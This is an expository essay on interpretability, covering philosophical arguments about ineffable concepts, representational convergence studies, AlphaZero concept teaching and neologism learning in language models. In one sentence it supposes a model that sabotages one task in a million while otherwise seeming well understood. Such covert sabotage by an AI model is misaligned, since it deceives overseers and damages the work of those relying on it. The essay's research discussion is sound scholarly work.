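The philosopher Thomas Hofweber reaches a conclusion similar to Davidson's with a different argument. He asks whether there are ineffable facts, meaning facts that a language like ours cannot express. Hofweber thinks that sentences like "There is a fact that we can't state" sum up an open-ended list of more specific claims that we could make ourselves, although they sound like claims about a remote object. "Something Ann believes is false" sums up a list such as "Ann believes it is Tuesday and it isn't, or Ann believes Paris is in Spain and it isn't". The list for ineffable facts would begin "snow is white and we can't state that snow is white". Every item on it is false, because anyone who writes out the item has just stated the fact. So, on this view, there are no ineffable facts.

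This argument is ingenious, but unless our language is special in some way that the nine-year-olds' is not, they could use it to reach a false conclusion. They could draw up the same kind of list in their own language and conclude that nothing was beyond them. General relativity would be missing from the list, and they would have no way to notice.

Another philosopher, Matti Eklund, considers languages that differ from ours in more than vocabulary. Most English sentences, such as "The kettle is hot", have one part that refers to a thing and another that describes it. In *Alien Structure* (2024), Eklund asks whether there could be languages whose basic parts do neither, and whether such a language might describe reality better than ours can. If such languages exist, we might be unable to translate them sentence by sentence.

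But people can learn languages without translating them. A baby learns her first language with no other to translate it into, and physics students learn to think about electric fields without an everyday word that means the same thing. So we may be able to learn a concept even if we can't translate it into our present language. The dog's trouble with cans is worse, because it can neither translate the idea nor learn it.

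### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch holds the most optimistic view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues for explanatory universality, the idea that any mind that can explain things at all can, given time and tools, understand anything that can be explained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this idea is modelled on a result about computers. In 1936 Turing showed that one fairly simple machine, given the right program and enough memory, can carry out any computation that any other such machine can. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same by following instructions. Deutsch therefore argues that a superior mind could differ from ours only in speed and memory, and that people can increase both with technology.

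If he is right, Wolpert's dog is a poor analogy for our own situation. People are above the threshold for universality because they can carry out an arbitrary list of instructions, which dogs can't do.

But someone who can carry out any computation can't necessarily understand every explanation. Suppose the players give the child in Edward's story a long list of instructions such as "If box 7 contains a 0, write a 1 in box 12". The instructions make up a program that searches for forced checkmates, though she doesn't know that. After following them for weeks, she reads off the right first move. She has carried out every step a computer would have, but she still doesn't understand why the player resigned. The philosopher John Searle made the same point in 1980 by imagining a man in a room who follows written rules for replying to messages in Chinese without understanding the messages.

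Deutsch could answer that understanding is also something a brain computes, so a universal machine can do it too. Suppose an alien scientist understands some theory, and a program captures everything the alien's brain does. A person could run this program on paper, but if anyone understood the theory, it would be the simulated alien. The person would be in the same position as the child. For the person to understand the theory, learning would have to change their own brain until it did the relevant part of what the alien's does. We can't infer from Turing's result how far a human brain can change.

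### Notation, instruments and other people

The philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry replied to McGinn in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, arguing that people may be able to arrive at a theory they cannot grasp intuitively. In a later paper with the physicist Taner Edis, they distinguished representational access, the ability to develop an accurate scientific account of something, from imaginative understanding, the ability to comprehend that account intuitively.

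Geometry gives a simple example. In a room, the distance from one corner to a point *x* metres along, *y* metres across and *z* metres up is

√(*x*² + *y*² + *z*²).

Nobody can picture a four-dimensional room, but a student can use the Pythagorean theorem to calculate that the point (1, 1, 1, 1) is √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 metres from the corner at (0, 0, 0, 0). She can also prove theorems about spaces with a hundred dimensions without being able to picture them.

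Boudry, Vlerick and Edis argue that we can't find the limits of human thought by examining one unaided brain. Hardly anyone can multiply 4,738 by 8,629 in their head, but most twelve-year-olds can do it on paper. Instruments convert things we can't perceive into forms we can. Cooperation extends our reach further. One 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson had more than 5,000 authors. People can also combine these aids, so it is hard to say in advance how far they can extend human thought.

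This is a good answer to anyone who infers our limits from the size of our working memory. It answers the dog example less well, because a tool helps only a mind that can use it, and a dog can't use a library. It is also unclear who understands the result when the work is spread over thousands of people and their computers. Each physicist may follow her own part of the Higgs measurement and trust colleagues for the rest. If one of those colleagues is an AI whose part nobody else can follow, the team may have an accurate account that no human in it understands.

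### Alien concepts and the principles of optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the dispute to neural networks by comparing the concepts a machine uses with those its human interpreter has. The interpreter may be able to learn many of the machine concepts she lacks. Alien concepts are those that matter to the machine's computation but that no human could learn.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe alien concepts as "effectively untranslatable" into human terms. This is a weaker condition than being impossible for humans to grasp, since people can learn concepts that they cannot translate.

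A researcher who found an alien concept would have trouble knowing that it was alien. Two of the three tests for a representation are whether the pattern carries information about a thing and whether it can misrepresent that thing, and both require her to know what the thing is. If she didn't understand the concept, she could at best sort inputs by a label that a machine supplied. She could still show that the network uses the pattern, but she couldn't tell whether the concept was alien or just not yet understood. No number of failed attempts to understand it would prove that it was alien, because someone might still succeed.

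Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand everything important about the behaviour of a certain class of intelligences or, in its weak form, most of what is important. They assume that people have plenty of time, concise explanations, memory aids and other tools. They invite other researchers to make both forms precise and then prove or refute them.

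Whether the strong principle is true depends largely on which intelligences belong to the undefined class. If the class contains only those that people can understand, the principle is true by definition. If it includes every possible intelligence that can explain things, the principle amounts to Deutsch's thesis applied to minds. It then assumes that being able to compute something is enough to understand it, which the example of the child with her list of instructions calls into question. It would also be false if Nagel, Fodor or McGinn were right about human limits and some intelligence relied on what lay beyond them. Davidson's and Hofweber's arguments don't answer this objection, because they show at most that we could *state* every truth about such an intelligence, and Edward's example shows that we might still fail to understand some of those truths.

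The weak principle is compatible with nearly all of these positions. Someone can agree with Nagel that reality contains things we will never conceive of, and still think that today's language models, which learned from human writing, rarely depend on such things. Davidson's argument gives the weak principle some support. If we can interpret most of what a model writes, we must share many concepts with it, at least in the part of its processing that produces the words.

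However, "most" needs a measure, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest the proportion of the variation in a model's behaviour that people can explain. By that measure, people could understand a model almost perfectly and still have no idea why it sabotages one task in a million.

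## How closely the concepts inside AI models match human ones

How much of a model people can understand depends partly on how many of its concepts they already have. To find out, researchers compare how systems that developed separately, such as a model and a human brain, arrange the same set of things. They can't compare the systems one activation at a time, because the five-hundredth unit of one network has no particular connection to the five-hundredth unit of another, or to any neuron in a brain.

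### Cats, dogs and cars

Suppose one network represents a dog as 0, a cat as 1 and a car as 5. Another uses two numbers for each: (3, 0) for the dog, (0, 0) for the cat and (0, 4) for the car. The activations have nothing obvious in common, but we can work out how far apart each network places the three things:

| Pair | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1 | 3 |
| Cat and car | 4 | 4 |
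| Dog and car | 5 | 5 |

In both networks, the cat and the dog are most alike, and the dog and the car are least alike. Each thing also has the same nearest neighbour in both. The proportions differ more. In the first network, the cat is four times as far from the car as from the dog, while in the second it is only a third farther. A measure based only on neighbours or rankings gives the two networks a perfect score, but the correlation between the two columns of distances is 0.96.

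People can take the same test by rating how alike two things are. The two systems can receive different kinds of input, such as a photograph of a cat and a sentence about it.

With a thousand items instead of three, researchers often take each item, list its ten nearest neighbours in each system, and calculate the share of neighbours that appear in both lists. The average share, called the neighbour score, is 1 if the lists always match and about 0.01 if the systems are unrelated.

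### The Platonic hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and according to the hypothesis, larger networks more accurately model the reality that produces them.

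Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the models that could do more tasks also resembled one another more. They then gave captions from Wikipedia to language models and the matching pictures to vision models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the pictures. But the neighbour score, which measures this match, reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

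They suggested several causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also proved a result about an idealized world. Some networks learn by distinguishing things that occur close together from things paired at random. Such a network does best when the similarity it assigns to two things *a* and *b* equals, up to a constant,

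log [P(*a* given *b*) / P(*a*)].

If leashes appear in 2 per cent of all scenes but in 20 per cent of scenes with a dog, the ratio is 10 and its natural logarithm is about 2.3. A network trained on pictures and one trained on sentences would both arrive at 2.3 if every event had exactly one picture and exactly one description, but real events do not meet this condition. Huh and colleagues themselves ask how words could convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, or how a picture could convey a belief in free speech.

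### Agreement about neighbours

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can appear similar by chance. On some similarity measures, networks with more units per layer score higher even if their representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

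To correct for both effects, they shuffled the data so that the captions no longer belonged to the pictures, and calculated the best match again many times. They then counted only the part of the real score *s* that exceeded a threshold *t*, which shuffled data rarely pass:

corrected score = (*s* − *t*) / (1 − *t*).

With a score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.20, for example, the corrected score is 0.125.

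They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. The correction lowered the correlation between a common measure of the whole arrangement and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The neighbour score's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree about which things are neighbours, but not about the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

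Shuffling guards against pure coincidence, but it doesn't show that the models have discovered the structure of reality. They could also agree because the internet is full of the same habits of description. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related objection, that the Platonic hypothesis can't tell real representation from spurious correlation without a stronger test of what a representation is about.

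Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. A collection of 1,024 pictures may contain only one other car to match with a red sports car facing left, so a vision model and a language model will both choose it as the nearest neighbour. In a collection of millions, the vision model might choose a car in the same pose and the language model a car of the same make. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the neighbour score for one pairing of a vision model with a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

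When the researchers let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, the score for pictures and text held steady, so the models' broad categories match. Longer captions helped only up to a point, which suggests that missing information does not fully explain the finer differences. Both kinds of model represent fine detail, but they organize it differently.

### A different world for each creature

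Biologists use the German word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that a creature can sense and that matters to it. A bee's *Umwelt* includes ultraviolet light but not red light. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to neural networks, arguing that two systems have similar representations to the extent that they have similar senses, tasks, experience and resources. A network that recognizes dog breeds will pick out different features from one that finds tumours, but that doesn't make either a worse model of the world.

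The Platonic view holds that the differences between capable systems are mostly errors that should shrink as the systems improve, while the Umwelt view holds that many of them are useful and will last. Bosch and colleagues point out that the known differences are systematic. For example, many vision models rely heavily on texture, while people rely more on an object's overall shape. This is evidence against every difference being noise, but it comes from a review of existing systems and can't rule out convergence among much more capable ones. The Umwelt view also allows for some representations that all systems share, such as one for solid obstacles.

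Two papers from the autumn of 2026 reopened the question of large-scale agreement. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, linked all 1,024 items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, and counted the links that two models shared. Larger models tended to share more links, which suggested agreement beyond immediate neighbours, though the agreement nearly vanished when the lengths of the links also had to match closely. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, proved that such a tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and found that these links made up about 88 per cent of the shared ones, so the tree had mostly measured the same thing as the neighbour score.

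Shi and colleagues also found that the Aristotelian correction may remove a real trend, because it corrects the best match over all the layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, models' overall arrangements still became more alike as the language models grew. So it is still unclear whether models are converging on a single arrangement, though they clearly share more than chance would produce.

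### Why separate minds might form the same concepts

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has a more general reason to expect AI models and humans to share concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the idea that most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away from it. A cyclist, for example, needs to know the pressure in a tyre, which summarises the effect of all the air molecules, but not where each molecule is. Wentworth expects many kinds of mind to settle on such summaries, and he thinks human concepts are largely made of them.

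He and David Lorell later turned part of this into mathematics. Imagine a bent coin that someone tosses 2,000 times. The first thousand tosses help us predict the second thousand, but only because they reveal how bent the coin is. Once we know the bias, call it *c*, the two halves tell us nothing more about each other:

P(first half, second half given *c*) = P(first half given *c*) × P(second half given *c*).

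We can also estimate the bias quite well from either half alone. Wentworth and Lorell proved that when a quantity meets both conditions, any other quantity that accounts for everything the halves have in common must approximately contain the first quantity's information. So if two observers make the same predictions about the coin, and one explains the link between the halves using something other than the bias, her explanation must still include the bias in some form.

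The theorem doesn't guarantee that a model stores the bias separately or in a way that people could recognize. It also applies only to concepts that meet both conditions, and nobody has shown that most of the concepts a large model uses meet them.

Convergence among models would be even weaker evidence that people understand the models' concepts. Pierucci and colleagues note that two models could independently arrive at the same distinction even if people had no adequate description of it. If five Go programs all recommend the same odd move, a club player has good reason to trust it, but she still doesn't know why it is good. To find out whether models share human concepts, researchers have to compare the models with people.

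### Picking the odd one out

One way to study human concepts is to show people three things and ask which is the odd one out. Given a cat, a dog and a car, most people choose the car. The THINGS project collected about 4.7 million such choices from more than 12,000 people, covering 1,854 everyday objects. Researchers then use a statistical method to find a small set of scales, or dimensions, that would account for the choices. One dimension might measure how closely an object is related to animals. Cats and dogs would both score high on it, which would help explain why people tend to group them together.

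In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues gave the test to a language model behind ChatGPT and to a Google model that also handles images. From 4.7 million of the models' choices, they derived 66 dimensions for each model, and these grouped objects much as people do. The researchers judged the dimensions interpretable, and some matched familiar categories such as animals and food.

Florian Mahner and colleagues, also in 2025, applied a similar method to an older network that only classifies photographs. They used its activations to work out which choices it would make, and obtained 70 dimensions. Many looked sensible at first sight, but visual properties dominated them much more than they dominate the human dimensions, which depend more on what things are and what they are for. We would expect this difference under the Umwelt hypothesis, because the network learned from pixels and labels, and its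 training never required knowledge of what objects are for.

These studies are good evidence that models share many everyday human concepts, but poor evidence about whether models also have others. Every object in the test has an English name, and the researchers interpret a dimension by finding something in common among the objects that score highest on it. People are good at finding such similarities even when the objects were chosen badly. The study of the ChatGPT model also used the model's answers, and a model may sort objects as people do without using the same concepts.

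### Signals that people can't see

Image recognition provides clear cases of models using information that people miss. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested this in 2019. They changed a photograph of a dog, for example, by amounts too small for people to notice until an existing network classified it as a frog, then labelled it "frog". They did the same across ten categories, so that every label looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on only these pictures. On ordinary photographs with ordinary labels, it was right about 44 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The changes that people couldn't see must have contained real information about the categories.

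Later work found that some of these features are fine-grained patterns that people largely overlook. A 2023 study found that the features were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, so they may partly be shortcuts that suit one kind of training. In the same year, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two copies of a picture, one altered slightly to make a network classify it as a cat, and asked which looked more like a cat. People felt they were guessing but chose the altered copy more often than chance, so human vision is apparently a little sensitive to the same signals.

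In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues caused more alarm by reporting that networks could tell a patient's recorded race from X-rays and other scans, which doctors can't do. When the researchers compared X-rays of two patients from different racial groups, the networks ranked the patients correctly 91 to 99 per cent of the time. Body size and differences in disease didn't explain the result. The networks still did well on X-rays filtered until people could hardly tell what they showed.

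William Lotter found part of the explanation in 2024. The networks' predictions depended on technical factors that differed between groups of patients, such as how a hospital processed the image and how much of the body it showed. Some of the signal therefore came from how staff took the picture, which is easy to understand once someone has thought of it. The rest of the signal still lacks a full explanation.

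In both cases there was something people couldn't perceive, and researchers have made progress with instruments and ordinary experiments. Neither case required a concept that people couldn't learn. But Gichoya and her colleagues discovered the X-ray signal only because they asked about race, which hospitals already record. A signal that matched nothing in the records would have been much harder to notice.

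### Looking for concepts without names

Pierucci and colleagues want researchers to search deliberately for xeno-representations, which they define as distinctions that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept available. This definition is weaker than that of an alien concept, which people could never learn. A xeno-representation might stop being one after somebody studies it for a week.

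Their proposal relies on the fact that researchers can locate a representation before they can say what it distinguishes. An astronomer can likewise give a faint object a catalogue number, measure its brightness every night and predict when it will next flare before anyone knows what it is.

A candidate must meet three conditions. It must appear reliably across a defined range of inputs. Altering it must affect the model's computation or behavior more than altering a random pattern of the same size would. Attempts to interpret it must give weak or inconsistent answers even though the pattern is stable. Pierucci and colleagues also recommend finding candidates in one set of data and testing them in another, because a search through enough patterns will find some that look striking by chance.

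The third part is the least convincing, because people may fail to name a pattern even when it consists of familiar concepts. If researchers accidentally isolate a mixture of "French", "cooking" and "Tuesday", it could be stable and affect the output, but one person would label it "restaurants" and another "school timetables". The angles in the network that did clock arithmetic could also have looked like a xeno-representation until Nanda and his colleagues recognized the trigonometry. Passing the test shows that nobody has interpreted the pattern yet.

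Pierucci and colleagues describe many possible xeno-representations, with names like "echoid" and "latent attractor", but have not found one in any real model. Activating an echoid would make distant words more likely to share a letter. A latent attractor would pull the network's activations towards the same region for apparently unrelated inputs. Pierucci and colleagues also ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A network can represent both as lists of numbers, so there is certainly a point halfway between them. They agree that this point means nothing unless the model uses it.

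They think nobody has found one because researchers have been looking for something else. To train a detector for lies, for instance, researchers must first label statements as true or false. The detector may show that the model represents truth, but it can't reveal a distinction that nobody labeled. Some methods start without labels and pick out recurring patterns in the model's activations, but researchers often judge even these methods by how many of the patterns they can name.

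This is a fair criticism. A long list of human concepts found inside models is little evidence of what proportion of the models' concepts are human. But a biased search isn't evidence that non-human concepts exist either. Even Pierucci and colleagues expect most familiar human concepts to turn up, and nobody knows how much else there is. Researchers could reduce the bias by choosing patterns according to how much they affect the model's behaviour, then reporting how many of them people could explain.

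### Concepts that don't fit together

People may also be able to detect a missing concept from contradictions among the concepts they already use. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with someone who believes the Earth is flat. She describes every location by its distances from the North and South Poles, and expects one to grow as the other shrinks. When she goes down a mine, she gets closer to both, which she can't make sense of until she has the concept of depth below the surface of a globe.

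The researchers define frustration by the signs of the three relationships between two known concepts and a hidden one. When the known concepts tend to move in opposite directions, the relationship between them is negative. If the hidden concept is positively related to both, or negatively related to both, the product of those two signs is positive. Frustration is the mismatch between that positive product and the negative relationship. Depth fits the definition because going deeper reduces both distances.

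The researchers tested the idea on 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic. They built a model that had to detect sarcasm using only two human concepts, positive feeling and negative feeling. A headline with more of one usually has less of the other, but strongly worded headlines tend to have more of both, so strength of feeling is a frustrating concept. The researchers compared the model's two concepts with patterns that another program had found in a language model's activations without labels. The concepts and the patterns conflicted measurably, and the conflict shrank when the researchers added strength of feeling as a third concept. They got a similar result with photographs of gulls and terns, where the missing concept was a solid wing pattern.

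The evidence is thin, since both results only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.0488, where the threshold is 0.05). The effect also appeared only when the researchers measured similarity with a method that gave more weight to whatever mattered for the task. And they knew the answers beforehand, because they had deliberately left out two ordinary human concepts. If the approach works on larger models, it could show researchers that their list of concepts is incomplete and point them to the pattern responsible, but they would still have to work out what the pattern means.

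## Whether people can learn concepts that a machine found first

Researchers have completely worked out at least one strange pattern inside a network, the angles that a small network uses for clock arithmetic.

### Adding by turning a dial

On a 12-hour clock, each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 9 o'clock is at 270 degrees and 5 o'clock is at 150. Turning the hand from 12 through both angles moves it 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, so it ends up at 2 o'clock. This gives the right answer to 9 + 5 on a clock, or "modulo 12", without subtracting 12.

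Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained networks to do such sums modulo 113. The one they studied most closely uses five dials at once. On the first dial, going up by one turns the hand by 14/113 of a circle, or about 45 degrees. On the others, the step is 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a circle. To add *a* and *b*, the network combines their angles on every dial and compares the result with each possible answer *c*. On a dial whose step is the angle *w*, the answer *c* scores

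cos(*w* × (*a* + *b* − *c*)),

which is 1 when the hands for *a* + *b* and *c* point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The network chooses the answer with the highest total.

A single dial would not be reliable. On the first dial, eight steps make 112/113 of a turn, so an answer that is 8 too large points almost exactly where the right answer does and scores 0.998. On the second dial, the same wrong answer points nearly the opposite way and scores −0.99. If all five dials count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the wrong one scores about 1.4.

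When the researchers removed the five dials from the network's computation, it did no better than chance. When they kept the dials and removed everything else, it did slightly better than it had originally. They had trained the network on 30 per cent of the possible sums, and for a long time it only memorized those. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it rather suddenly became able to do nearly all the others. Because the researchers knew the method, they could see that the dials had been forming gradually well before then, which the network's answers had not shown. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, researchers later explained the delay as a competition between memorizing and the general method. Their explanation correctly predicted new effects, such as a network that goes back to memorizing when researchers train it further on too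 few examples.

Large language models seem to do something similar. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with six to eight billion weights add numbers below 100. Each model represents a number by its place on a straight line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Together these make a kind of helix. On the circle that repeats every 10, 37 is at 252 degrees and 25 is at 180. To add the two numbers, the model combines these angles to get 432 degrees, or 72 after a full turn, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 62.

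To test this, the researchers replaced a model's activations for one number with those that the helix predicts for another. This shifted the model towards the new answer about 86 per cent as far as inserting the other number's real activations did. The description of these larger models is still partial, because the helix explained division and multiplication less well, and other researchers think that models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb.

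A method can therefore be quite unlike any human method and still have a description people can understand. But people recognized the angles because they already knew trigonometry. Finding out whether people can learn a concept they don't already have requires trying to teach them one.

### Lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that human players lacked, then tried to teach those concepts to four grandmasters.

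They began with positions in which AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it preferred different moves, because these were likely to involve ideas it had learned late. AlphaZero chooses a move by looking ahead along many possible continuations. The researchers recorded the network's activations at each step of the continuation it preferred, *z*⁺, and of others that it rejected, *z*⁻. Then they looked for a list of multipliers *v*, one for each activation, such that at every step

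*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻,

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose three activations are (3, 1, 2) in the preferred continuation and (1, 1, 4) in a rejected one. The multipliers (1, 0, 0) give 3 and 1, so they meet the condition. The method favours lists with few numbers other than zero, on the principle that a concept should leave out whatever is irrelevant. The researchers treated each list as a possible concept, something that AlphaZero's plan increases. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

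This produced many candidates, and the researchers filtered them twice. They first tested whether each concept could be taught. For each one, they looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than a fifth of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained this earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. A concept passed if the earlier version improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

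The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from games between strong human players through the network. In one late layer, the activations varied in 8,269 independent ways for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The researchers kept a concept if they could reconstruct it better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from the same number of patterns in human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 175 out of every 10,000 candidates would have passed both filters.

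Each of the four grandmasters had won a world championship in classical or blitz chess. They first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Then they studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They got no explanation in words, and nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move.

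| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, where it provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The apparently wasted move weakens the defences of Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" and explained what the advanced pawn changed. The grandmaster's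 score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

### How much the grandmasters learned

The gain is encouraging but uncertain. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and point out that some puzzles may have been harder than others. They report an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which makes the result look too precise. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, so the ordinary standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. With that larger error, the improvement would probably still be real, but the evidence for it would be weaker.

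Even a real improvement might not come from learning the particular concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might start looking for odd moves. The researchers think this is less likely with players who are always searching for unobvious ideas. They could have checked by showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions, as they did with the student network.

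The scores may also understate what the players learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but then played something else. It also describes a player who apparently failed to learn a concept that involved giving up material for space. This player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, but rejected AlphaZero's move in a different puzzle afterwards because the opponent seemed able to keep an extra pawn.

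The researchers struggled to put the concepts into words. They describe one, roughly, as dynamic manoeuvres across the whole board, and admit that it may not be clear what the puzzles for a concept have in common. If the grandmasters did learn these concepts, they learned them from examples, without a definition. That would be a problem for the view that people can understand only what someone has described to them. A defender of the description argument could reply that AlphaZero's continuations are descriptions, and that the grandmasters could grasp them because they already knew so much chess.

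The teachability filter limits what we can learn from the study about alien concepts. If AlphaZero had a concept that no student could pick up from examples, the researchers would have discarded it before any grandmaster saw it. We can't tell how many concepts were like this. The share discarded, 97.6 per cent, is not an estimate of that number, because the paper attributes the figure to the choice of student, and every available student may already have known many of the discarded concepts.

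The filter could also have let through concepts that people can't learn. The student was an earlier version of the same network, and what is easy for it may be impossible for a person. The five concepts on which scores didn't rise are only weak evidence of this. Only one or a few players tried each concept, with four puzzles beforehand and about four afterwards, so bad luck could easily explain the lack of improvement.

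The study is therefore good evidence that people can learn some concepts that a machine found first. It is consistent with the weak principle of explanatory optimism but doesn't test it. To test it, researchers would have to choose concepts by how much they matter to AlphaZero's play, whether or not another network could learn them.

### Move 37

The best-known example of a machine's idea that puzzled experts comes from Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Players had long taught that such a move, so early in the game, gives the opponent too much territory along the side. The part of AlphaGo trained on human games to predict a person's moves estimated the chance of this one at about one in 10,000,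 but AlphaGo's search rated it highly. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying. He lost the game, and later the match by four games to one.

Hewitt and colleagues use move 37 as an example of a machine concept and write that people have yet to understand the general idea behind it. Go players have explanations, such as that the stone gains influence over the centre, but it is easy to find reasons for a move once everybody knows that it worked. If people started to play better, that would be a stronger sign that they had learned the concept.

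In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published a study of more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a modern Go program to estimate how much each move helped or harmed the player's chances of winning. The quality of play had changed little for decades, but it rose after programs surpassed people. Players also tried more moves that nobody had recorded before in the same position, and these moves became better on average. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that professionals improved most in the early part of the game, and that younger players gained more than older ones.

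The opening is also where memorizing is easiest. Before AlphaGo, most professionals thought it was a mistake to invade a corner at a certain point early in the game. Now they do it routinely, and a player could copy the invasion from a program without knowing why it is good. The studies show that people can benefit from a machine's discoveries, but they are weaker evidence that people now have the concepts that led the machine to those discoveries.

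### New words

Chess players have words such as "fork" and "pin" for patterns that would take a sentence or more to describe. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining words like these for the concepts of language models, and have a method for teaching a model a new word.

A language model first turns each word it receives into a list of numbers. The researchers make up a word, give it its own list of numbers, and put it into requests. For each request they supply two replies, one that fits the word's intended meaning and one that doesn't. Training then adjusts the new word's numbers until the model favours the fitting replies. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before when a request doesn't contain the word.

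They tried this with Gemma, a small language model from Google that was bad at keeping to a requested length. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe of 600 to 1,000 words, it fell 344 words short. They trained a new word to replace "ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". None of Gemma's replies to the test requests met the length limits without the new word, but many more did with it.

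Another word was supposed to make replies more varied. The researchers asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, where one of the nine was correct. Someone who guesses at random finds the correct number within *n* guesses with probability

1 − (8/9)ⁿ,

which is 69 per cent after 10 guesses and 99 per cent after 40. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7. A guesser who never tries anything else can't do better than 2 in 9, or 22 per cent, and Gemma reached only about 20 per cent even after 100 guesses. With the new word in the request, its guesses varied much more and its chances rose sharply.

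In both experiments, people taught a human concept to a machine. A third experiment started from the machine's own concept instead. The researchers had Gemma mark its own replies from 1 to 5, then trained a word on the differences between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies, so that the word stood for Gemma's idea of a good reply. When asked for replies that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote effusive ones in rich language and gave them an average of 3.8. When asked for replies that were extremely *not* good, it gave the results an average of 3.2, and for the tiramisu recipe it refused to help with hazardous cooking. A person can learn something from this about how Gemma marks replies, although the difference in scores is small.

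In a follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained seven new words for a later version of Gemma, for things like flattery, short replies and wrong answers, and asked it what they meant. On average, the words moved Gemma 92 per cent of the way from its usual behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples. The researchers then asked Gemma questions about each word, had a stronger model summarize the answers as an instruction, and used the instruction in place of the word. The instructions moved Gemma 83 per cent of the way on average, so its answers contained a good deal of correct information about the words. But for a word that made Gemma use "like" too often, the instruction moved it only 32 per cent of the way.

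Single-word synonyms did much worse, and some were odd. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence replies. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's replies fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened the median reply from Gemini, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it means brevity to these models but not to people.

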